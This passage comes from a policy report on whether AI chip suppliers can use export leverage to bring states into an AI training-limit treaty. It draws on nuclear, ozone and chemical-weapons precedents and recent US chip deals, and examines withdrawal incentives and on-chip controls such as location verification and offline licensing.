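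Dependence can also make a country abandon nuclear work it has already begun. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* examines Taiwan, which relied on the United States for both reactor fuel and security. Taiwan gave up reprocessing work under American pressure in the 1970s and closed a research reactor in 1988. Pakistan, another of the book's cases, depended less on the United States and built a bomb.

Applied to chips, these findings suggest that supplier states would have more success with a Gulf state that has not yet hosted forbidden AI work than with China, which is already replacing foreign technology. They also suggest that the threat would work better before a potential haven has built an industry around the work. But Miller's studies are about weapons programmes, and a country could avoid starting one without joining a treaty, so the results are only indirect evidence about membership.

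Restraint also has to bring relief from sanctions. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, a 2019 commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argues that the United States has damaged its credibility on this point. It kept sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, and backed the overthrow of Libya's government eight years after Libya gave up its weapons programmes. In 2018 it reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

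Such decisions make a state that complies more likely to be punished, which lowers p in the joining condition. Miller proposes consulting Congress more closely on agreements and giving relief quickly. Miller also suggests putting proliferation ahead of other disputes, so that a country can get some benefit without first satisfying Washington on everything. A Gulf government that joined an AI treaty would want the same assurance about its chips.

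### How rival suppliers agreed on common terms

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common terms for nuclear exports. These meetings were the start of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in almost everything else, but neither wanted its customers to acquire nuclear weapons.

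The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first guidelines, published in 1978, required inspections of exported items but not of the buyer's other nuclear facilities. France and West Germany opposed a stricter rule, so the United States imposed one alone in its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 and lost business to countries without one.

The exporters agreed on the stricter rule only in 1992. From then on, they would make new sales to a country without recognised nuclear weapons only if inspectors covered all of its nuclear activities. West Germany had announced in 1990 that it would require such inspections, and Britain and France followed in 1991. That year inspectors also discovered how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear weapons programme while a member of the NPT.

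This gave the suppliers as a group much of the leverage that the United States alone had lost. Argentina and Brazil, both customers of West German companies, signed an agreement in 1991 to accept full inspections and later joined the NPT. Pressure from suppliers may have helped, but civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries and were already opening their nuclear sites to each other.

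The Nuclear Suppliers Group's shared export rules did not stop determined governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* notes that India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan got enrichment or reprocessing technology either secretly or before the group existed. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India from its full-inspection rule, although India had not joined the NPT. China joined the group in 2004 but has kept building reactors in Pakistan, saying that earlier agreements allow it.

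A chip coalition could end up granting exemptions like India's. If a non-party is a large enough market or a useful enough ally, the suppliers may decide that selling to it matters more than upholding the rule. Smaller states would then have reason to hold out for the same treatment.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, limits trade with non-parties according to how dangerous each chemical is. Members may transfer the most dangerous chemicals only to one another. The convention allowed members to trade a second group, which has some commercial uses, with non-parties only until 2000. Members can still export a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, to non-parties if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals will not be used in weapons or re-exported.

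These rules probably influenced the United States. The American chemical industry told senators that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention days before it took effect. But the United States had helped to write the treaty and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the trade rules reinforced a choice it was close to making anyway. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have still not joined, despite the trade rules.

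The three-year delay may be a useful model for AI chips. It gave governments time to join before they lost anything, and they knew in advance when the loss would come. But a country could use a similar delay to stockpile chips.

### How the chip case compares

The table compares each threat at the time suppliers made it. The nuclear case has two rows because the suppliers' position changed so much.

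| Case | Suppliers | Outsiders' alternatives | Payments to joiners | Fit with AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Several industrial countries, most of them founding members | South Korea could probably have supplied itself within years | A dedicated fund, with $240 million for its first three years | Weak on supply, better on market access |
| American nuclear fuel, 1978 | The United States, the Soviet Union and European groups | A rival seller straight away, or years to build a plant | No common fund | Close, but in a market where the monopoly had already gone |
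| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992 | Most exporters, but not yet China | Mainly secret programmes, taking years | None from the group | Close, if China joined the suppliers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Many countries, most of them soon members | Few sellers of the restricted chemicals outside the treaty | No fund for joining | Weak, because no few states controlled supply |

Chip suppliers have one advantage over all of these groups, which is that they have fewer competitors. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 chip controls at the White House, told Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. China therefore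 needs much longer to replace Western chips than Tarapur's operators needed to find French fuel.

In other ways the chip threat is weaker. Installed chips keep running without new supply, whereas a reactor eventually shuts down without new fuel. The chip suppliers also have no agreed fund and no treaty for anyone to join. India and China held out for money before joining the ozone treaty, even though losing the ozone layer would have harmed their own people. A Gulf state may therefore want much more than permission to keep buying chips.

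South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol because of the threat to its exports, even though it could have made its own CFCs. An AI coalition could apply similar pressure with the import restrictions described earlier. These would have more effect as more countries joined, but they might be open to legal challenge. Barrett thought the Montreal measures plainly violated the world trade rule against discrimination, although nobody had complained.

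The chip suppliers' group also doesn't include the rival seller, China, whereas the nuclear group included the Soviet Union from the start. The Soviet Union gave up some possible sales because it too feared the spread of nuclear weapons. China would have a similar reason to refuse chips to a haven state only if it saw dangerous AI projects there as a threat to itself.

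## What chip access has been traded for so far

The US government has bargained with chip access several times since 2024. It has mostly asked buyers to drop Chinese suppliers, invest in the United States and keep chips out of China, and it has never asked a state to join an AI treaty in return.

### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2023 G42 was buying American chips while running Huawei equipment and holding shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the company.

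G42 had already begun to cut its ties to China. Its chief executive said in December 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and by February 2024 its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement on security and export rules, drafted in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. American licences later let Microsoft send the UAE the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 6,800 H100s. G42 made its main concessions before Washington imposed any penalty, as Drezner's account of threats would predict.

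The assurance agreement also committed both companies to "responsible AI", but its text is not public, so the phrase may mean little. A month later, at a summit in Seoul, G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Signing was probably not a condition of getting chips, since fifteen other companies also signed, including China's Zhipu, which the US put on its Entity List eight months later.

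### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the whole world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including the other four supplier states | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including the Gulf states, India, Singapore and Poland | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, and more for companies that passed a security review |
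| 3 | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

A government in the second tier could double its chip cap by signing an arrangement with Washington to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with America's. This was the closest any government has come to a standing offer of chips in return for signing an agreement.

The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to protect against theft and misuse abroad. This restriction did not limit what anyone could train.

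Companies and allied governments protested. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier, and the rule included no published criteria for moving up. A treaty might cause less resentment, because each state would choose its status by joining or staying out.

In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text on the books until November 2026. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the delay let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Because the offer to double a country's cap lapsed so early, we don't know how many governments would have signed.

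### The Gulf deals

President Trump toured the Gulf the same week his administration abandoned the rule, and made bilateral deals there instead. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand more to follow over five years. The UAE got a preliminary agreement to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the country.

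If the chips were B300s, G42's share alone would equal about 390,000 H100s a year. That is nearly eight times the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule had set for the whole UAE over three years.

In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was getting at home. It had already pledged in March to invest $1.4 trillion in America over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. The UAE also agreed to align its national security rules with Washington's, prevent chips from being diverted, and check the identity of customers who rent computing power. Neither government announced any limit on the AI models that companies could train there.

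The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Washington began issuing licences in the autumn of 2025, after the UAE had prepared its matching investments. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. At the ratio used for Marsa, the two approvals together equal about 270,000 H100s, or nearly a third of Huawei's output in 2026, so China could not easily have matched the offer.

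The Gulf states gave up less for the chips than the amounts they pledged to invest, because an investor keeps the asset and earns a return on it. A Gulf fund that earned 6% a year on $10 billion in American data centres, when it could have earned 8% elsewhere, would give up $200 million a year. Gulf funds were also investing heavily in the United States before anyone offered them chips, so part of the money would have gone there anyway.

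The UAE deal also changes the haven problem. If four fifths of the chips go to American companies, companies that Washington can regulate directly would control most of the training that could break a future treaty.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed its declaration with the United States at the start. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February. The Netherlands, home to the maker of the best lithography machines, and Taiwan, home to the maker of the best chips, took part in the first meeting but did not sign there.

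The declaration is not binding. Its signatories agree to reduce excessive dependence on a few suppliers, protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries of concern, and respond together to dumping and overcapacity. It does not promise any member a specific quantity of chips, and it has no rules on training or testing AI.

Pax Silica brings chip suppliers together with large buyers, which a treaty coalition would also need to do. But its members joined to depend less on China, so it would be an awkward base for an agreement that China is supposed to join.

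### The American rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented compute on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the risk of diversion there is unacceptable, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). American companies are exempt only if the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian data centre company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor building in Malaysia does not need.

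Officials will decide case by case on licences for data centres that rent "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across all linked data centres. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese company renting just under 760 H100s could exceed the training limit in the MIRI draft in about 16 days, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate for 10,000 chips. Washington chose its threshold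 to slow Chinese frontier developers, and a treaty that adopted MIRI's training limit would need a much lower one.

The most important part of the rule for potential haven states is Commerce's warning that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. The treaty designs propose much the same penalties for non-parties. But a government could avoid Commerce's penalties by policing its chips, regardless of what AI it allowed companies to train.

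The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which was the only provision in these episodes that dealt directly with AI models.

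Singapore's first response was to review the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). All five governments can still seek changes, since the public comment period runs until 19 January.

Singapore and Malaysia had both already cooperated with Washington. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. In July 2025, days after reports that Washington planned to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exports of American AI chips. This is good evidence that a threat can quickly produce a new national law.

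Both countries still ended up on the list. Washington had some reason to include Malaysia, given the large gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. But a government that signs a declaration or passes a law to protect its chip supply, and then loses easy access anyway, has less reason to make the next concession. In the joining condition, this lowers p, because the chance of losing chips while cooperating has gone up.

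### The three summits with China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, the first in Beijing in May. At that meeting they talked about guardrails for AI but signed nothing, and the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed for China were still not being shipped in September, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted in June that neither side had announced new export controls or tariffs. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that avoiding such measures was one of Beijing's aims. If so, Washington could offer not to tighten its export controls further, which would be a smaller concession than selling China better chips.

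Before the Washington summit in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's opening remarks sounded more open to rules. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him saying AI should always remain "under human control".

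The two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit's other results, as listed in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, include tariffs, coal, rare earths and military communications, but not chip controls.

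The Shenzhen summit took place on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the new rule. Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he also said he opposed strong AI regulation.

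Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, saying that AI should not be able to launch major military operations without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

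Bessent also said that the H200 remained the best Nvidia chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". That sounds like a refusal to allow better chips, although Bessent did not say whether Xi had asked for them. Chip controls seem to have been absent from the published results in Beijing and Washington, and Trump kept the existing limit in Shenzhen. Neither government publicly offered to change its position on chips in return for a commitment on AI.

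The military statement has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, the United States tightened its chip controls. In both years, China accepted a general principle about AI while American restrictions were getting stricter. This suggests that offering chips is unnecessary for agreements this vague, which don't require either side to give up anything it wants or admit inspectors.

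A binding limit would be harder. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because of how much each values AI in their competition.

### Why AI rules have not been part of the price

| Episode | What Washington offered or withheld | What it asked for | What it obtained | Rules about AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
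| G42, 2024 | Licences for American chips | A break with Chinese suppliers, and security controls | Both, in G42's commitments | A general promise of "responsible AI" |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Capped supply, with higher caps for partners | Aligned export controls and security | Nothing, as it went unenforced | Export controls on model weights |
| Gulf deals, from 2025 | Several hundred thousand chips or more for each country | Investment, and protection against diversion | Large pledges and security terms | None announced |
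| Pax Silica, from 2025 | Partnership, with no fixed quantity of chips | Supply chains less dependent on China | A non-binding declaration | None |
| Rule of November 2026 | Licences for five countries and for renting to Chinese firms | Checks on customers and action against evasion | Too early to tell | None |
| China summits, 2026 | No new chip access | No AI commitment in return for chips | No exchange involving chips | An incident channel and general statements, separate from chips |

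Chip access has mostly been traded for investment, alignment against China and protection against diversion. Among the completed deals, only G42's promise of responsible AI is even a partial exception, and the public cannot see how much it requires.

The lack of training limits in the Gulf chip deals is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what Gulf governments would accept. There is no public sign that the UAE or Saudi Arabia refused such a limit, or that Washington proposed one. The Trump administration opposes strong regulation of AI at home, so it had little reason to ask for it abroad. If a later administration asked for limits, Gulf governments might be quite willing to accept them, or they might prefer to go without some of the chips.

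The deals suggest that governments could administer a chips-for-membership bargain, at least for large data centres. The US government has approved sales to named companies, released chips in stages and made licences depend on security and reporting. The UAE has accepted checks on who rents its computing power. A treaty would also need checks on what those customers do with it, but the Commerce Department could add a limit on training runs to the same licences.

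It is much less certain that a state would accept an AI treaty's terms in exchange for chips. A government that accepts a deal reveals only that it valued the chips at least as much as what it gave up. G42 could replace Huawei's equipment with American equipment, and Gulf investors expect to profit from their American data centres. A haven state that accepted a limit on training would lose customers and might get nothing similar in return. It would also have to admit inspectors for as long as the treaty lasted, whereas removing Chinese hardware is mostly a one-time job.

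Requiring treaty membership would also add to what Washington asks of Gulf governments, which have already given investment and security commitments in return for chip access. They could see the new demand as the kind of open-ended pressure that, in the model by Clayton and colleagues, drives buyers to look for substitutes. Promising longer or larger licences in return would make the demand easier to accept.

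Washington still has many chpip deliveries to bargain over. If a Gulf state's computing power grew at the projected world rate, about 85% of what it had two years from now would come from chips not yet delivered. Washington could attach AI rules to any of those deliveries it has not yet licensed.

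## Whether members stay once the leverage is gone

A state that joins an AI treaty to get chips has less reason to stay as other sellers' chips improve. In the earlier worked example, a cut-off cost a state $10 billion a year, minus the share s it could replace, and the suppliers had a 50% chance of carrying out their threat. Membership cost $12 billion over five years, or $2.4 billion a year if spread evenly. In the first year, when s is 10%, staying avoids an expected loss of $4.5 billion. If s rises by 10 percentage points a year, that benefit falls by $0.5 billion a year and reaches $2 billion in the sixth year. The state then leaves because membership costs more than the loss it avoids.

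### The commitment problem

The state could promise at the start to remain a member for good, but nobody could make it keep the promise. James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to reach it is that a side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. It will want better terms later, and there is no court above states to hold it to the old ones. The declining side may then prefer to fight while it can still win.

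Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds that large, fast shifts in power are the dangerous ones. The rising side can try to make up for its future demands by conceding more now, but it can concede only what it has today. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than those concessions can cover.

In the chip case, the equivalent of an early war is continued denial of chips. If Washington expects China to sign a treaty, import millions of Nvidia chips and then leave once it has its own EUV machines, it may prefer to sell China nothing. A Gulf state's promise to stay is weak for a similar reason, because its alternatives to American chips will improve as China's chipmaking does. It could pay in advance by investing in American data centres, but that would not prevent forbidden training runs in the Gulf in the 2030s.

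China's slow progress in lithography makes Powell's condition less worrying. If the suppliers' leverage declines over a decade, they can adjust the terms before anyone leaves. A member might then stay but ask every few years for fewer inspections or a higher training limit. A sudden break is more likely if Beijing decides to export chips on a large scale.

Suppliers also have to make a believable promise of restraint, as in the model by Clayton and colleagues. This should get easier with time, because a supplier with a Chinese competitor cannot pressure its customers much. Over the same period, customers' promises to stay become harder to believe.

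### Ikenberry's institutional bargain

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry is more hopeful about what a declining power can achieve. *After Victory* (2001) studies the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and the end of the Cold War. The winner of such a war has more power than it can expect to keep. It can use that power to dominate others, or to build institutions that limit its own behaviour and give weaker states a say. In return for these institutions, the weaker states accept an order that suits the winner, and the institutions may preserve that order after the winner's advantage has shrunk. They last partly because laws, agencies and careers come to depend on them, which makes them hard to replace.

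On Ikenberry's account, a treaty that bound only the chip buyers would last about as long as the West's chip monopoly. To keep members after that, Washington would have to bind itself too. It could obey the same training limit as everyone else, admit inspectors to American data centres, and share control of the body that approves members' chip orders.

The institutions the United States built after 1945 are Ikenberry's best case, but a weak test of whether institutions outlast their founder's power, because the United States remained their strongest member. Some members dropped obligations that had become burdensome. France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance. In 1971 President Nixon stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold, which undermined the fixed exchange rate system, but the International Monetary Fund survived.

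A chip treaty could decline in the same way, with every state still a member but no one enforcing the training limit any longer. Powell's argument implies roughly the same outcome when power shifts slowly. The theories differ more on what suppliers should do at the start. Fearon's and Powell's arguments support keeping physical control over what members receive, while Ikenberry's supports giving up some control so that members trust the arrangement.

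### Replacement chips and rented chips

Chips wear out and become obsolete, so members have to keep buying them. They also need spare parts and software updates, which suppliers can cut off immediately. But a member that has finished building its data centres needs far fewer chips than one that is still expanding. If chips last five years on average, Marsa, the imaginary emirate with 400,000 H100-equivalents, needs 80,000 replacements a year. That is 9% of Huawei's 2026 output, whereas the 390,000 Marsa first wanted came to 44%. The West therefore has much less leverage over a member that is only replacing chips, and China could take over as its supplier sooner.

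Renting out chips gives suppliers more leverage than selling them, because the owner can cut off a state as soon as it leaves. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that renting would also earn American firms ongoing income instead of a single payment. The owner could let customers use American models without handing over the weights.

A government that wants to avoid depending on data centres abroad will value rented chips less than its own, which lowers v in the joining condition. AI Frontiers suggests that such a government might prefer a partnership in which an American AI company helps build data centres and runs services in its country. For treaty purposes, this falls between renting and selling. The American operator could switch off the service, but a host government that was leaving the treaty anyway could seize the building and the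 chips.

### Control built into chips

Suppliers could keep some control over chips they have sold by building it into the hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes three ways to do this.

Location verification uses the speed of light. A server sends a short signal to the chip and times the reply. If the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

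d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers in 4 milliseconds is within 600 kilometres. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in China cannot normally pass for one beside a server in Dubai. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the secret key with which each chip identifies itself, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

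A bandwidth limit restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed, much like the slow connections in the chips that Belfield would sell to less trusted states. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Answering users' questions takes much less communication between chips than training does. A state with such chips could therefore leave the treaty and keep its AI services running, but it would struggle to train a large model unless it removed the limit.

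Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it has a valid licence. The chip uses up the licence as it works, so it does not need a constant connection to the supplier. If members received licences for 90 days of full use at a time, a state that left would lose most of its computing power within about three months.

| Arrangement | What a departing state keeps | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
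| Ordinary sale | All its chips, but no new supplies or support | In use |
| Rental abroad | Nothing | In use |
| Location verification | All its chips, though others know roughly where they are | Available on some current chips |
| Bandwidth limit | Its AI services, but little capacity for large training runs | Feasible with small changes, but needs inspectors or tamper-proof hardware |
| Offline licensing | Its chips until the licences run out | Needs research before it could withstand a government |

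Licensing would also make it much harder for China to rescue a departing member. If Marsa kept its existing chips, it would need only 80,000 replacements a year from Huawei, but if the chips all shut down, it would need 400,000 at once, or 45% of Huawei's 2026 output.

CNAS notes that many chips already have parts of the necessary technology. Some companies sell licences that let them switch off certain features remotely, and others check that only approved software is running. Most of these protections are too weak to stop a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, such as a government that has left a treaty. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* therefore advises against using such features to justify selling chips to China or Russia.

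One plan, written for the export rules of early 2025, proposes giving less trusted neutral countries better terms if they buy chips with certified security features. A company in such a country could buy the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had those features. A treaty could make a similar offer, with larger deliveries for members that accept licensed chips.

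Nvidia objected to remote shut-off features in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). CNAS accepts that bad designs are dangerous, citing the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for the government. But CNAS argues that good designs need no secret access.

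An openly declared licence would still frighten buyers if Washington alone could refuse to renew it. A Gulf government would be giving a foreign president the power to shut off the chips its hospitals and banks run on, and might buy worse Chinese chips to avoid that. It might accept the same licence requirement if a treaty body issued the licences under published rules and could refuse them only to a country that broke the treaty or left it. Suppliers may therefore have to accept the kind of self-restraint Ikenberry describes before they can get the physical control needed to address Fearon's problem.

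### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove where their chips are. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The announcement gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million this year. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show that a chip in the Gulf has not gone to China, but it might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in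 Malaysia.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require such checks for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. Either location signals or periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman objects that audits at predictable times let owners move chips before the inspectors arrive.

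Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, they might not be required until late 2030, only a few years before Chinese chips might be widely available. The bill would also allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors could use it later.

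In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia now imposes location checks on its own customers, so the association's doubts look overstated for rough location, though they may be fair for stronger mechanisms.

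The House committee approved the bill a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The bill is now part of the negotiations over the same defence bill as the MATCH Act. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last needed to attach them to the defence bill. Congress has not yet voted on the final text.

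The act would help suppliers locate chips, but its basic requirement would not let them shut any down. A location check would not affect a state that left a treaty openly and kept its chips in their original buildings.

### Benefits that do not depend on chips

Members have a lasting reason to stay if the treaty gives them something that Huawei cannot sell, such as information from inspections. A government that worries about dangerous AI projects elsewhere gains from knowing what American, Chinese and neighbouring data centres are doing, and it would lose that information by leaving. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. States with little fear of AI would gain less, and these probably include some potential havens.

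Shared benefits like those O'Keefe proposes could also keep those states in the treaty if it provided them every year, because a member that left would lose the next year's benefits. Money paid on joining would not give members that reason to stay.

Suppose the state in the worked example also receives benefits worth $1 billion a year, which it would certainly lose by leaving. In the sixth year, its membership is worth $3 billion instead of $2 billion, which is more than the $2.4 billion cost. It leaves in the eighth year, when s reaches 80%, two years later than it would without the benefits. To keep the state in after it could replace every chip, the benefits would have to be worth at least $2.4 billion a year. Suppliers could also reduce the cost of membership, for example by placing supervised commercial work in the member's data centres to replace the projects it turns away.

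### Terms for leaving

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause in 2003. It kept its reactor and nuclear material, and tested a bomb in 2006. Many governments have since argued that a state that withdraws should not keep what it acquired as a member.

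American law requires nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that lack nuclear weapons to let the United States demand back the equipment and material it supplied if the buyer tests a nuclear explosive or ends its international inspections. This is a partial model for a chip treaty, which could require a departing member to return its chips or shut them down under inspection. Suppliers could strengthen the legal claim by leasing chips instead of selling them, because they would still own any chips that a departing member kept.

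A state that has decided to leave may ignore the clause, and other members could hardly remove 400,000 chips by force. Offline licences would help because they expire without anyone having to enter the country. Even without such licences, a state that ignored the clause would be in breach rather than withdrawing lawfully, which might make it easier for the other members to agree on import restrictions. A one-year notice period, with deliveries stopping on the first day, would give those members time to prepare a response and the departing government time to reconsider.

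Terms that made leaving almost impossible could keep states from joining. Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that the option to withdraw encourages governments to accept broader or deeper commitments than they otherwise would. A Gulf state might therefore join a treaty under which leaving would mean losing its imported chips, but reject one that also threatened its other trade with the suppliers.

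### China as a fellow supplier

All these measures try to keep members in the treaty while Chinese chips become a better alternative. If China joined as a supplier and also refused to sell to non-parties, its progress would no longer make it easier for countries to leave. A haven state would then depend on smuggled chips and any it could make itself, and most countries could make very few.

The earlier formula for losing a supplier shows how much this could matter. Suppose Western companies hold 80% of a Gulf state's chip market and Chinese companies 18%, with ε still at 3. If only the Western companies stopped selling, the state's effective cost of chips would rise about 2.2 times. If the Chinese companies stopped too, it would rise about sevenfold, because their small share is nearly all that remains once the Western companies leave. The Nuclear Suppliers Group showed that rival powers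 can agree on such export terms, although it made exceptions.

China would gain from this arrangement. A training limit would at first restrict American companies more than Chinese ones, because the Americans have far more compute. Chinese inspectors would see inside American data centres. China would share control over which other countries could build large AI projects, including any near its borders. It might also get better chips or relief from export controls.

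However, China would have to admit foreign inspectors to sites it may prefer to hide, and accept limits while it was still behind, which some officials would see as freezing an American lead. It would also give up the influence it could win by selling chips to countries that Washington had refused to supply. It loses little by this today, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home, but it would lose much more in the late 2030s. Beijing's promise not to sell would therefore become harder to rely on over time, like any promise from a side that is growing stronger.

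Suppose that by then a non-party would pay China $5 billion more than the normal price for chips in the first year, because nobody else would sell to it. If the other suppliers responded by selling to it too, the extra profit would disappear after that year. Even if the treaty were worth only $1 billion a year to China, China would then gain more over ten years by keeping it than by breaking it. But the other suppliers might hesitate to sell, since their chips would strengthen the haven state they had been trying to stop.

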